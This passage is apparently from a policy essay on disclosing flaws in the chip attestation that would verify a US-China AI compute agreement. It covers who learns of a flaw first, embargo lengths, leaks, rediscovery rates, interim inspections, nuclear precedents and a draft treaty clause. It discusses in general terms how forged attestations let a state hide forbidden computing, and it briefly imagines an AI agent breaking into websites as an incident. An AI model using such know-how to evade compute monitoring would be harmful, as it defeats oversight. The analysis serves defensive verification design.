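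The US government gave other organisations clearer guidance. In 2019 the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional association that publishes journals, restricted Huawei employees' work as reviewers. The South China Morning Post's *US-based engineering body IEEE reinstates Huawei employees to peer review process* (2019) reported that the IEEE lifted the restrictions after the government confirmed that export controls did not apply to its publishing. In June 2020 the Commerce Department also let companies release some technology to Huawei without a licence when they worked together on international standards, according to *U.S. Commerce Department Clarifies Rules for Dealing with Huawei in Standards Setting* (2020). That change came more than a year after Huawei went on the Entity List. Such a delay would be much too long for a body holding a report of a new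 flaw, so both states would need to exempt the body before the first report arrived.

An exemption would not protect the body from politics. In March 2022, a month after Russia invaded Ukraine, FIRST suspended a team at the Russian security company Kaspersky. Kaspersky (2022) calls this a blow to trust between experts and does not say what reasons FIRST gave. Two rival states would most need a neutral body during a crisis, when they would also be under the most pressure to cut ties with it. The body would also be an attractive target for spies, who could find several unrepaired flaws in one place. Keeping few reports, and only briefly, would limit the damage from a theft.

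### Everyone at once, through publication

Publication makes the most sense for a flaw that nobody can repair. Paul Kocher, who helped discover Spectre, told the National Academies workshop that manufacturers might go on making vulnerable designs for up to 30 years, even if new ones were available immediately. With no repair to wait for, an embargo on such a flaw has no natural end. Publishing the flaw lets everyone decide what to stop trusting, and neither state has to wonder what the other has heard in secret.

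Early publication would mostly harm people outside the agreement. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law argues that early disclosure may offer users little, because they often cannot protect themselves, while it makes attacks more likely. A hospital or bank with data in an enclave would bear some of that risk for the sake of a treaty between two governments. Publication would not make the states equal either, because the faster team of engineers would still have a working attack first, even if every team started from the same paper.

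The Center's argument is weaker for the agreement itself, because a relying party can refuse the affected statements without waiting for a patch. The finder could also publish in two stages, first a warning that names the chip and then, some weeks later, the method. This gives customers time to move their most sensitive data, but it also starts a race to work out the method from the warning. Manion noted that surprise over Meltdown drew attention away from problems that may have been more urgent. Under an agreement, public alarm could lead politicians to denounce the other side before anyone had checked whether it had cheated.

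Finders in most countries could publish without breaking the reporting laws, but those in China would generally have to wait for a fix.

### The six orders compared

The judgements in this table are rough, and they assume that the first recipient follows the rule.

| First recipient | Speed of repair | Head start | Risk of leaks | Fit with reporting laws | Would finders report? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
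| Chipmaker, then large customers | Fast, if the right companies hear early | Possibly months, for the state whose companies hear first | High once customers know | Good, but Chinese server makers must tell MIIT within two days | Yes, most already do |
| Chipmaker's home government | Slower, unless it pushes for a repair | Potentially long, for the home state | Low | Poor for finders in China | Many foreign finders would not |
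| Relying party | Slow until the inspected party hears | Days or more, for the relying party | Low at first, then inspections may reveal the flaw | Poor in China, uncertain in the US | Some, mainly its own citizens |
| Both states together | Fast, if the chipmaker hears too | None in time, but one side may gain more | Moderate | Poor for finders in China, better if a foreign chipmaker sends the notice | Probably, if they can report through the chipmaker |
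| Neutral body | Fast, if it brings in the chipmaker immediately | As for both states together, if the body keeps the secret | Moderate, with a risk of theft | Needs exemptions in both states | Probably, if they trust it |
| Everyone | Slow to start, with strong public pressure | None in time, but the faster engineers gain more | The secret ends immediately | Good in most countries, poor in China | Some would, but many prefer to wait for a fix |

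None of the six does well in every column, but some could work in sequence. The best sequence depends on whose chips have the flaw.

### When both states use the same foreign chip

Suppose two rival states use the same model of chip to check each other's data centres, and the chip's designer is in a third country outside the agreement. Each state is both a relying party and an inspected party, so a rule to tell the relying party first would mean telling both states.

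The best sequence is to tell the designer first, then both states on the same day, before any customer. The designer can confirm the flaw and start on a repair without either state knowing. Customers must wait because a Chinese server maker, once notified, would have two days to report the flaw to MIIT. In the earlier example of the European university, telling both states on the same afternoon would have prevented the Chinese government's head start.

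This sequence depends on the designer keeping the flaw secret for the first weeks, even from its own government, and on interim measures that can begin within days of the notice. If those measures took months, the state with more chips or faster engineers would gain in the way the table of hidden computing shows. The sequence would help most with a flaw the designer can repair. If no repair is possible, the designer needs only enough time to confirm the flaw before telling both states, and publication could follow soon after.

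This case is harder when the designer is American and the United States is a party. Beijing would have little reason to believe that an American company had told Washington nothing in the first weeks. It would be better for a neutral body to send both notices, provided that both states had already exempted it from their rules. Even then, the designer would need to know about the flaw early to repair it, so the body could shorten the period of suspicion but not remove it.

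### When each state uses its own chips

If the United States uses American chips and China uses Chinese ones, a flaw in the Chinese chip lets only China forge attestations, and only a Chinese company can repair it. Telling the chipmaker first would in practice mean telling China, the inspected party, because the company must report the flaw to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT).

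If a flaw allows only forgery, telling the relying party first works best here. The United States would check the sites by other means for a few days, and then the finder would write to the Chinese company. This assumes that inspectors can reach the sites that quickly, that their visits do not reveal why they came, and that the finder is outside China. It also assumes that the United States would let the finder write to the company on time. If any of these conditions fails, telling both sides at the same time would be safer.

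The order should be reversed if the flaw only exposes data, because China's secrets would then be at risk and warning the United States first would help a possible thief. It makes sense to first warn the state that the flaw can hurt. But many flaws, including TEE.fail, can hurt both states. Neither then has a clear claim to hear first, so notifying both at the same time is again the safer choice.

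Whether the attack needs physical access can settle some of these mixed cases. If it requires a device inside the server, the relying party usually cannot use it on machines in its rival's territory. Warning the relying party first is then fairly safe even if the flaw exposes data, unless the rival also keeps secrets in buildings the relying party controls. This reasoning does not apply to a flaw that can be exploited through software alone.

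Existing law would lead different finders to tell different parties. If a Chinese researcher broke an American chip, China, as the relying party, might hear early through its industry ministry, MIIT. But if an American university broke its own country's chip and told only the maker, nobody would have to tell China. Two states could therefore sign an agreement with identical duties and still have very different chances of hearing about flaws in each other's chips.

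### When an intelligence service finds the flaw

All six orders apply only if the finder wants to tell somebody. An intelligence service may prefer not to report a flaw that could let its state forge attestations or read its rival's secrets. The US process for deciding whether to disclose such flaws allows the government to keep them secret, and changing who is told first would not affect that decision.

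If an intelligence service finds a flaw and keeps it secret, outside researchers are the best hope, because any of them might find the same flaw and report it. The best order of disclosure in that case is the one that keeps the most independent researchers reporting. Telling the chipmaker first has a strong advantage because researchers already do it and can do it lawfully in all three jurisdictions. The chipmaker or a neutral body should then warn both states quickly. This assumes that outsiders can find the flaw. A university can buy a server and take it apart, but it may never obtain a purpose-built verification device that only governments own.

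Sending reports to the home government first is the worst option. That government would learn of every flaw outsiders discover, and it could ask the chipmaker to delay the repair because its intelligence service might want to keep the flaw secret. Telling the relying party first has a similar problem if that party's intelligence service wants to read the other side's data.

A service may want to disclose a flaw, for example because it suspects that its rival has found it too. It might still hesitate to reveal how it found the flaw, or even that it was looking. A neutral body that accepted anonymous reports would make disclosure easier, though the rival would have good reason to distrust such reports. The test with random fingerprints could show that the flaw was real, but not whether the finder had been using it for years before reporting it.

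## How long to keep the flaw secret, and what to do meanwhile

Once the first recipients know of a flaw, someone has to decide when to tell everyone else. An embargo ordinarily lasts until a fix is ready or a deadline passes. Under an agreement between rivals, a party that knows of the flaw can exploit it to cheat for as long as it stays secret, so the parties also need something else to rely on while attestation is in doubt.

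### What sets an embargo's length

To repair a flaw, the manufacturer writes a fix, the companies that depend on it test it, and operators install it. Perhaps the best-known rule for how long this should take is Google Project Zero's *90+30 policy*, which gives a manufacturer 90 days from the report to release a fix. Project Zero publishes the details 30 days after the release so that users have time to install the fix. If the fix comes out on day 47, for example, Project Zero publishes on day 77. If no fix appears, it publishes on day 90, although it may allow 14 days' grace to a manufacturer that has nearly finished. If attackers are already using the flaw, the manufacturer gets seven days instead of 90.

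Google Project Zero (2019) reports in its FAQ, updated in July 2025, that manufacturers fixed 95.5% of 2,131 flaws by the deadline. It had extended the deadline in only ten cases. Meltdown and Spectre took the longest, at 216 days, and four of the others concerned modem chips.

Hardware flaws often take longer to fix because one company can rarely repair them alone. According to the Linux kernel document *Embargoed hardware issues*, they usually affect every operating system, and some software fixes depend on new firmware from the chipmaker. Secrecy slows the work further. Linux developers who repair such a flaw communicate by encrypted email and must not test patches on their employers' shared computers. If they want help from someone outside the organisations that already know about the flaw, whoever reported it has five working days to object. The developers ask that an embargo last no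 longer than the engineering requires, and they dislike extending one to suit a conference date.

In Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency*, a public list of the team's reports, five Linux kernel flaws reported in 2026 took between 7 and 31 days to fix, while six flaws in two makes of graphics processor took between 84 and 101 days. The comparison is rough because the sample is small and some of the six may have been in the chips' driver software rather than the chips themselves.

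Processor flaws can take much longer than that. Foreshadow stayed secret for 223 days, and FABRICKED, the 2026 attack on AMD's servers, for at least 226. About half of FABRICKED's wait came after AMD had released its main fixes. Waiting after a fix is released gives operators time to install it, but if the operator may be cheating, a relying party would want that wait to be as short as possible.

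When a manufacturer declines to fix a flaw, Project Zero publishes the technical details, on the view that a bug the manufacturer does not consider worth fixing needs no secrecy. Intel and AMD had no plans to fix the flaws behind the attacks of 2025, so under this rule the embargo would have ended when they declined. The parties to an agreement would need a different reason to keep such a flaw secret, such as time to arrange inspections.

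### How secrets get out early

Repair work can reveal a flaw, as it did with Meltdown. A more recent example is Dirty Frag, a pair of flaws that let an ordinary user take complete control of most Linux machines. The researcher Hyunwoo Kim reported them privately to the kernel's maintainers on 29 and 30 April 2026 and sent patches to a mailing list for networking developers, according to Help Net Security's *Dirty Frag* (2026). This was standard procedure. Linux networking developers often fix a flaw in the open and tell only a closed group why the fix matters, as jefftk explains in *AI is Breaking Two Vulnerability Cultures* (2026).

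On 7 May Kim sent the details to a private list that Linux distributors use to prepare updates, with an embargo until 12 May. The embargo lasted just under four hours. A developer known as Trevor published one of the flaws that day and told iTnews (*Parallel bug discovery triggers premature Linux LPE disclosure*) that it had been visible in a public code change. Trevor had not known about the embargo and said he could not break one he had never entered into.

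Project Zero treats a public patch as disclosure, because attackers study patches to find the flaws they fix. Willy Tarreau, a kernel maintainer, tries to make this harder by removing unneeded details from the descriptions of his fixes. Obenour (2026), in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, quotes him and another developer, who objected that leaving out details also hides a fix's importance from the people who need to install it.

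In January 2025 Asus accidentally exposed a flaw in AMD's processors before AMD was ready to publish. The processors are supposed to accept new microcode, the low-level code that controls how they carry out instructions, only if AMD has signed it. The flaw was in that check. Asus listed the fix in the release notes for a test version of its motherboard firmware. Ormandy noticed the entry and posted it to a public security list on 21 January, adding that people were already discussing how to extract the patch (Ormandy 2025, *AMD Microcode Signature Verification Vulnerability*). Asus took the page down. AMD and Google published their joint disclosure in February, according to TechTarget's *AMD, Google disclose Zen processor microcode vulnerability*.

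An attacker needed administrator rights on the machine and the ability to write malicious microcode. An inspected party would automatically have those rights and could probably acquire that ability. Before the full disclosure, SC Media reported that experts thought the flaw might compromise Secure Encrypted Virtualization, the family of features that includes SEV-SNP. The Asus page revealed that the flaw existed and which check was at fault. None of these accounts describes anyone using this information to build an attack before AMD published.

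Microsoft's experience in 2025 was potentially more serious, but the evidence of a leak is weaker. The company's Active Protections Program gives security software companies early details of flaws so that their products can block attacks. In May, a researcher at a hacking contest demonstrated a flaw in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software. Members received notices on 24 June, 3 July and 7 July, according to Outlook Business' *Microsoft Probes Whether Chinese Hackers Used Security Alert to Exploit SharePoint Flaw*. Microsoft saw the first attacks on 7 July.

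Microsoft investigated whether a member had leaked the details. It also cut back early notice for members in countries, including China, that require companies to report flaws to the government, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Microsoft Curbs Early Warnings to China Firms About Flaws* (2025). These members now receive a general written description instead of code that demonstrates the attack, Paganini reported in *After SharePoint attacks, Microsoft stops sharing PoC exploit code with China* (2025).

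The dates and the new restriction are well documented, but the leak is only suspected. Kaohoon International's *Microsoft Limits Chinese Access to Early Alert for Cybersecurity Breach* mentions experts who thought the timing made a leak possible. Attackers could also have found the flaw themselves, or heard about it some other way after the contest. The programme had had trouble before. In 2012 Microsoft blamed a Chinese company for leaking details of a Windows flaw, and another leak was suspected in 2021, according to TecnetOne, a security company.

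Microsoft changed its policy without waiting for proof, and a state that suspected its rival of misusing a notice probably wouldn't wait either. But Microsoft's remedy, giving some recipients only a summary instead of the working attack, would not suit an agreement between states. The side that received the working attack would have a head start, even if both sides were notified on the same day.

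### How often someone else finds the same flaw

An embargo can also fail if someone else independently finds the flaw while it is still secret. In *Taking Stock* (2017), Herr, Schneier and Morris estimated how often this happens in the Chrome and Firefox browsers, Google's Android system and OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. In their first version, they found that between 15% and 20% of more than 4,300 flaws were rediscovered within a year, according to Naked Security. They revised the paper three months later and lowered the overall figure to 12.7%, with 10.8% for Chrome and 21.9% for Android.

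RAND, an American research institute, published a much lower estimate of about 5.7% a year. It also found that flaws stayed unknown to the public for an average of 6.9 years after they were first discovered. Flashpoint, a security company, quotes both figures from RAND's press release.

The two studies probably disagree because they looked at different kinds of flaw. RAND's data came from flaws that their finders had kept private, some of which were still unknown to the public. Someone who wants to keep using a flaw has reason to choose one that others are unlikely to find. Herr and colleagues studied popular software that many people search at once, and they could count a second discovery only if the finder reported it. Neither approach would reliably detect a second finder who kept quiet, as an intelligence service would, so the true rates may be higher.

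Neither study measured rediscovery for processors. A university can examine Chrome's source code for free, whereas an attack like TEE.fail needs a server, special equipment and people who know how to use it. That should make rediscovery less common. But the few teams with these skills read the same papers and attend the same conferences, so one published attack can lead several of them to the next. A second team, whose members had helped to find Meltdown, discovered Foreshadow 20 days after the first report.

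### Whether AI has shortened embargoes

AI systems can now find security flaws in large numbers. In its Glasswing project, Anthropic gave its model Claude Mythos Preview to about 50 partner organisations. By Anthropic's own count, reported by The Decoder, they found more than 10,000 flaws in the first month that they rated high or critical. Anthropic has since published a dashboard that separates Claude's severity ratings from those of outside security firms and the software's maintainers.

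Anthropic says its model finds flaws faster than people can check and repair them. The company has nevertheless kept what it calls the industry's longstanding convention, which allows 90 days before publication, or about 45 days after a patch if that comes sooner. The argument for a shorter embargo is that other people with similar models will probably find the same flaw. Finding flaws faster does not by itself justify a shorter embargo, because writing and testing a fix may take as long as before.

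Linux developers have changed their rules for that reason. In a message on 6 May 2026, Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, proposed that every security flaw found by AI should be public (quoted in Peisach, 2026, *Documentation*). He called such flaws "pretty much by definition not secret", according to Tom's Hardware. *Security bugs*, in the Linux kernel documentation, now instructs anyone who finds a flaw with AI assistance to treat it as public but withhold the code that triggers it. The stated reason is that several researchers tend to report the same flaw, often on the same day. For other flaws, the developers will hold back a finished fix for at most seven days, or 14 in exceptional cases.

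Jeremy Stanley of the Open Infrastructure Foundation was tempted to give up embargoes for AI-found flaws, and Coopersmith (2026), in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, thought other overloaded maintainers agreed. Greg Dahlman, another developer, was less convinced. Stanley had also suggested keeping AI tools away from embargoed work, but Dahlman pointed out that two-week embargoes end long before a company could train a new model on anything typed into the old one. He thought AI had made flaws much easier to find but not equally easy to repair, and that shorter embargoes would not solve that.

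Actual embargo lengths have changed less than the rules. Openwall, a security project that hosts the distributors' private list, publishes figures for each report. In 2025 the list handled 79 reports, with a median embargo of 6.99 days. In the first ten months of 2026 it handled 139, with a median of 6.73 days. The mean rose from 6.95 to 8.62 days, partly because a few reports stayed under embargo longer. The longest embargo, 58 days, was for a report that the list's public posting called "AI slop".

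These figures have two weaknesses as evidence about AI. The list already limited embargoes to about two weeks, so the figures could not show a fall from months to days. And if people report AI-found flaws publicly, as the kernel developers now ask, those flaws may never reach the private list. Two Linux embargoes ended within four hours in May 2026, but one was Dirty Frag, which Trevor says involved no AI.

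It is uncertain how much of this applies to attestation. Current models read source code well, but they cannot install a device between a processor and its memory. AI may help more with software attacks, like FABRICKED, and with working out what a firmware update fixes. A state could also run its own models on technical documents it had obtained secretly. Rediscovery rates from 2017 are therefore probably too low for flaws in widely available code, but there is little evidence on whether they are too low for physical attacks.

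### The expected head start

A simple formula relates rediscovery to the value of an embargo. Suppose that one party learns of a flaw on day 0 and the embargo ends on day *T*. The other party has a constant chance *r* per day of learning about the flaw by itself, whether through research, spying or a leak. The chance that it still does not know on day *t* is e^(−rt). Adding up those chances over the whole embargo gives the average length of the head start:

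expected head start = (1 − e^(−rT)) / r

A 223-day embargo gives an expected head start of about 212 days if the yearly chance of independent discovery is 15%, and about 20 days if independent discovery takes 20 days on average. The table also includes a rate between these two. All the rates are illustrative.

| Length of embargo | Expected head start at a 15% chance a year | If discovery takes 100 days on average | If discovery takes 20 days on average |
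|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 14 days | 13 days | 10 days |
| 90 days | 88 days | 59 days | 20 days |
| 223 days | 212 days | 89 days | 20 days |

The published estimates differ by a factor of almost four, but this hardly changes the result. RAND's 5.7% a year gives 219 days, and the 21.9% for Android gives 207. Only a much higher rate would make a long embargo tolerable on this measure. In the earlier example of 100,000 diverted chips, the difference between 212 and 20 days would amount to about 6.6 × 10²⁶ operations, more than Epoch AI's estimate for training Grok 4.

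Foreshadow's 20 days cannot establish a rate for processor flaws, because it is only one case. Even if the constant-chance model were correct, a single gap of 20 days would be consistent, at the usual 95% confidence level, with any average between about 5 days and more than two years. Foreshadow may also be unrepresentative, since people remember it partly because two teams found it.

The chance of rediscovery is unlikely to stay constant over time. Herr and colleagues found that more than 60% of rediscoveries in Chrome and Android came within a month of the first report. About 22 of every 100 Android flaws were rediscovered, so at least 13 were rediscovered in the first month. A flaw that isn't rediscovered in that month is therefore less likely to be found in any later month, and the party that knows about it may keep its advantage for a long time.

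In commercial disclosure, frequent rediscovery is a reason to publish sooner, because attackers probably know about the flaw already. Between rivals, the formula gives the longest head start when rediscovery is rare. But it measures one side's advantage over the other, not the total amount of cheating. Frequent rediscovery is no safer for the agreement, because two states that both secretly know of a flaw can both cheat. A long embargo is therefore dangerous in either case if the parties keep relying on attestation while it lasts.

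### What to do before the repair

No states have used interim measures for chip attestation, so their likely effects are inferred from how the flaws and checks work. A relying party could start with the measures that disturb the other side least.

The mildest measure is to mark attestations as provisional. The relying party keeps collecting them but stops counting them as proof of compliance and makes no concessions based on them. It should also re-examine old attestations, since a cheat may have found the flaw first. The relying party can do all of this in its own records without the other side noticing. This limits what a cheat can gain from a forged attestation, though it doesn't catch anyone by itself.

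Preserving logs requires slightly more of the inspected party, which would keep its records of computing jobs, network traffic, power use, repairs and visits to the building. Because it controls those records, it could rewrite them later. To guard against this, it could send the relying party a cryptographic fingerprint of each day's logs, which reveals nothing about their contents but would expose any later change. A cheating party could still write false logs from the start, but it would have to make them consistent with one another before knowing which ones an inspector would request.

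Additional inspections and power monitoring provide evidence that does not depend on the flawed chip. Inspectors could count the machines, check seals and open some servers to look for devices attached to the memory. Meters could show whether supposedly idle chips were running. Meters would be less useful if the inspected party had declared the chips busy, because a hall of chips answering customers' questions may draw about as much power as one training a model. A few more visits a month might also not achieve the daily detection chance of about 7.6% required in the earlier example.

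The most intrusive measure is to pause the affected machines. This stops forbidden computing on the declared machines, and the relying party can check it fairly easily because a switched-off data hall uses very little power. But a pause is very expensive, and few governments would accept one on a rival's word that a flaw exists. Assuming each of 100,000 chips earns $2 an hour, a pause would cost $4.8 million a day, or about $430 million over 90 days.

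A compromise would be to leave the machines running but impose the limits that Scher and Thiergart suggest on data transfer between groups of chips. Administrators made a similar trade with the Linux flaw Dirty Frag. One temporary defence was to switch off the faulty parts of the system, but iTnews reported that anyone who did so went without a feature that secures network traffic until the repair arrived.

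These measures mainly address forgery. If a flaw instead exposes data, marking attestations as provisional does not protect it, and inspections may come after a thief has copied the model. The owner has to remove its secrets from the affected enclaves, replace any passwords or keys inside them, and stop new tests until the parties find safer machines. That can mean pausing a few machines immediately while the rest keep running.

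### When the response reveals the flaw

The inspected party can see most of the useful interim measures, and a sudden burst of inspections could show its engineers where to look for a flaw they may not know about. But if the relying party does nothing, a rival that already knows of the flaw can keep cheating.

Drills could hide the response to a real flaw. Suppose the parties agree to tighten their checks four times a year at random, and a real flaw appears about once a year. Any one tightening then has a one in five chance of being a response to a real flaw. But the drills would have to look the same as a real response and last about as long. That is plausible for a week of extra inspections, but no state would shut down its data centres for three months for a drill. Drills therefore work best for the first days after a discovery, while the finder and the manufacturer confirm the flaw.

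After that, the parties could announce that statements from a certain chip may be forged, without explaining how. Project Zero has tried a more limited version since July 2025. Within about a week of reporting a flaw, it publishes the manufacturer's name, the product and the dates. Willis (2025), announcing the trial for Project Zero, called this "an alert, not a blueprint for attackers" and argued that nobody should be surprised that complex software has flaws. The security writer Bruce Schneier wrote in *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy* (2025) that he had mixed feelings about the idea.

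The trial was still running in November 2026. One entry shows that Project Zero reported a flaw in AMD's Radeon graphics line on 9 October, with a deadline of 7 January 2027. That is very little help to an attacker, since Radeon covers a great deal of hardware and software. An announcement that a chip's attestations can be forged would help much more, because a capable team would know to examine the attestation key, the code that uses it and the memory it passes through.

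For a forgery flaw, the announcement is probably still worth the risk if the interim measures begin on the same day. Even if the rival's engineers rediscover the technique within a month, they gain little from forging statements that the relying party has stopped accepting. Without an announcement, a cheat that already knew about the flaw could expect to use it undisturbed for more than 200 days, at the rediscovery rates published in 2017. The announcement also prevents either side from saving the news for a more damaging moment. If the measures were not ready, an announcement would mainly help cheats find the flaw.

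Announcing the effect of an exposure flaw is riskier. A state can stop trusting a statement in a moment, but moving secrets out of thousands of machines may take weeks, and an announcement would prompt thieves to search for the flaw before the owners had finished. Privately warning both states shortly before the public announcement would give them some time. Commercial customers would hear later than the states, and some might lose data as a result.

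Withholding the technique makes the claim harder to check. A state could invent a flaw to make its rival pause valuable machines, or dismiss a genuine warning as invented. The test with random fingerprints could settle whether a claimed forgery flaw is real, because the finder shows the effect without revealing the method. For a flaw that exposes data, a state could place a random number in an enclave on its own machine and ask the finder to read it. But the state would have to record everything that happened to the machine during the test, and its engineers might learn from that record how the attack works.

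A fix does not cancel stolen keys, so the interim period should end only when the manufacturer has issued new attestation keys to the repaired chips and revoked the old ones. If someone could have stolen a chip's device identity key, the relying party would need to keep using other checks until the inspected party replaced that chip.

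## Writing the disclosure rule into an agreement

Two governments will find it easiest to agree on who is told about a flaw, and in what order, before anyone has found one. Once a flaw is found, each government knows whether it would benefit from delay. If the flaw allows forgery and only China's data centres use the affected chip, each week of secrecy helps China and hurts the United States. Before then, neither knows whose chips will have the next flaw or what it will break, so both have some reason to accept a rule that treats them alike.

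They would not be entirely ignorant even then. A government with more chips or better engineers than its rival can guess that it will gain from most flaws, and one whose intelligence service already holds a few knows that it will. But trying to change the rule later would be risky, because a government that suddenly asked for longer embargoes on forgery flaws would give its rival a good reason to look for one.

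### What existing proposals leave out

No published draft AI agreement or verification proposal appears to have a rule for whom to tell when someone finds a flaw in the verification hardware. MIRI recommends research into more secure chips in its summary, but it gives no procedure for when someone shows how to extract a chip's key.

Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, comes closer. He imagines an agreement under which the United States and China declare every training run above a certain size. A jointly governed secretariat would receive records of chip use, and the parties would settle in advance what counts as a significant breach and what the consequences are. He also wants a panel, trusted by both sides, to test the system for weaknesses and publish its conclusions and how uncertain they are, while keeping its methods secret. This would help the parties agree on how serious a weakness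 is, but it would not settle who learns of it first.

### What nuclear agreements require

In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to notify each other immediately if their missile warning systems detected unidentified objects, or if they saw signs of interference with those systems, whenever this could create a risk of nuclear war. They were to send urgent messages over the existing hotline. The Federation of American Scientists notes that the agreement has no end date and commits the parties to consult on questions that arise. An AI agreement could likewise require states to give notice when they see signs of trouble, without waiting for proof of who caused it. But states would have less motive to comply, because silence about a false alarm could have led to deaths on both sides, while a state that keeps quiet about a flaw in attestation may benefit from it.

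The *Agreement on the Establishment of Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers* (1987) gave the United States and the Soviet Union each a permanent office for such messages. The American centre later ran similar links with Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine in support of two arms control treaties. *Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers* (Gottemoeller and Zhukov, 2023) reports that Americans feared a misunderstanding or a third country might set off a nuclear war, while Soviet leaders feared a direct conflict with an increasingly powerful United States. A state afraid of forged attestations and a state afraid of losing its models could likewise share a notice system. An office that passes on routine messages every week would also attract less attention when it passed on an urgent one.

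The 1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident is more specific about what a notice must contain. It covers accidents that could spread radioactive material across a border and affect another country's safety. The state concerned must notify the countries that may be affected "forthwith", directly or through the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). It must give the time, place and nature of the accident, then add the likely cause, the expected course of the release and its protective measures as this information becomes available. Each party must also keep a contact point available at all hours. States may choose whether to report accidents with nuclear weapons.

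Governments adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident five months after Chernobyl. A Swedish power station had detected that accident before the Soviet Union announced it. Radioactive fallout can reveal an accident even when the government responsible says nothing. A flaw in a chip releases nothing that drifts across a border, so a similar duty to report one would be much easier to ignore.

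Consultative commissions let states raise doubts privately. The *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems* (1972) created one in which American and Soviet officials could discuss compliance, including unintended interference with the satellites and other means each side used to monitor the other. Such interference is fairly similar to a flaw in attestation, since both concern the evidence of compliance rather than compliance itself. But the commission usually met only a few times a year and could not rule on disputes. The United States complained in 1983 about a large radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, and the Soviet government did not admit until 1989 that the radar broke the treaty.

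Nuclear inspectors also have experience with flawed equipment. The IAEA puts seals on containers to show whether anyone has opened them. Over many years, Roger Johnston's team at Los Alamos National Laboratory tested more than 200 kinds of seal, including some used or being considered for nuclear safeguards, and found quick ways to defeat all of them. The IAEA has specialists look for weaknesses before it approves equipment, keeps their findings confidential, and often uses cameras alongside seals. In effect, the party relying on the seals learns about flaws first. This works because the IAEA owns the seals and can replace them on its next visit, and because no bank or hospital depends on them. It also helps that the IAEA is an inspectorate rather than a rival state with its own data centres.

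The United Nations has a norm on reporting computer flaws. In 2015 experts from 20 governments, including those of the United States, China and Russia, agreed that states should "encourage responsible reporting" of vulnerabilities in information and communications technology and share information about remedies. A further report in 2021 suggested legal protection for researchers. The norm is voluntary, names no recipient for reports and sets no deadline. It has coexisted with both China's two-day reporting rule and the American process that lets agencies keep some flaws secret.

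### The US-China incident channel

On 25 September 2026, after a summit in Washington, the White House announced that the United States and China would set up a communication channel for AI incidents. China's State Council confirmed it the next day. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both statements, which are almost identical except that President Trump prefers the term "super intelligence" to "AI". Neither quoted passage defines an incident. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) notes that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement.

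Most of the commentary since has been about AI systems that misbehave. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that one likely trigger would be an AI agent breaking into websites in either country. He added that both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents. The Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻 previewed the November talks in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, which it took from an account linked to the state broadcaster. The preview called for rules on which incidents to report, how quickly, what to share, and what happens to a side that doesn't report. A rule on disclosing flaws would need to cover the same four points.

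On 10 November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, described the channel as a direct way for the US and China to alert each other to serious incidents (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). After Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). No written statement released after the talks included this agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* noted that neither government had explained how anyone would monitor compliance. The two sides had scheduled another round of talks for 27 November, according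 to *中美人工智慧對話 登場* on the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網.

These announcements don't extend the channel to flaws in verification technology, and a flaw that nobody has exploited may not count as an incident. The two governments could use the channel for notices about flaws if they ever agreed to rely on attestation. But Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told The Straits Times that an arms control treaty for AI is "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future" (*What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*).

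### An illustrative clause

The clause below is for two rival states that rely on the same chip models. It assumes a joint body, meaning a neutral technical body that both states staff and trust enough to test reports of flaws. No government has proposed the clause. Its deadlines are guesses that negotiators would change, and setting them would be a political judgement about how much doubt to accept. Daley recalls that the same was true of inspections under a nuclear test ban in 1963, when the Soviet Union offered three a year and the United States asked for seven.

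1. **Trigger.** The clause applies to any flaw that may let someone forge attestations from a listed chip, or read data in an enclave that a party uses under the agreement. A report is enough if the joint body can test it. Nobody needs to have exploited the flaw.
2. **First report.** A chip designer that learns of such a flaw tells the joint body within 24 hours. A government agency, or a contractor working for one, does so within 72 hours. Outside researchers may tell either the designer or the joint body.
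3. **Notice to both states.** The joint body has seven days to test the report. It then sends both states the same notice at the same moment, marked "unconfirmed" if testing is unfinished. Until then, the designer tells no customer and no government.
4. **Content.** The notice lists the affected chips and firmware. It states whether the flaw allows forgery, exposes data or does both, whether an attacker needs physical access, whether a repair is possible, and who else knows. It leaves out the method.
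5. **Interim measures.** As soon as the notice arrives, attestations from the affected chips become provisional and the inspected party preserves its logs. Extra inspections begin within 48 hours. Either state may remove its secrets from the affected enclaves. The measures end when the designer has repaired the chips and replaced any keys that someone could have stolen.
6. **Publication.** The joint body names the chips and the effect of the flaw in public 14 days after the notice. It publishes the method 30 days after a fix is ready, or 180 days after the notice if that comes sooner. Only both states together can extend these periods.
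7. **Researchers.** Neither state punishes anyone for finding a flaw in equipment they were entitled to test, or for reporting it under this clause. Both suspend any law that would stop such a report or send it to one government first.
8. **No inference of cheating.** Neither state may treat a flaw, or a report of one, as proof that the other has cheated or as a reason to leave the agreement. Each may still act on other evidence.

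The trigger avoids the gap in Europe's reporting law, which requires notice only when attackers are exploiting a flaw. It also applies before anyone has confirmed the flaw, since a designer could otherwise delay the notice by testing slowly. This will cause occasional false alarms, and a state might even send bogus reports to prompt inspections of its rival. But the joint body could reject reports it has no way to test, and the inspections would apply to both sides.

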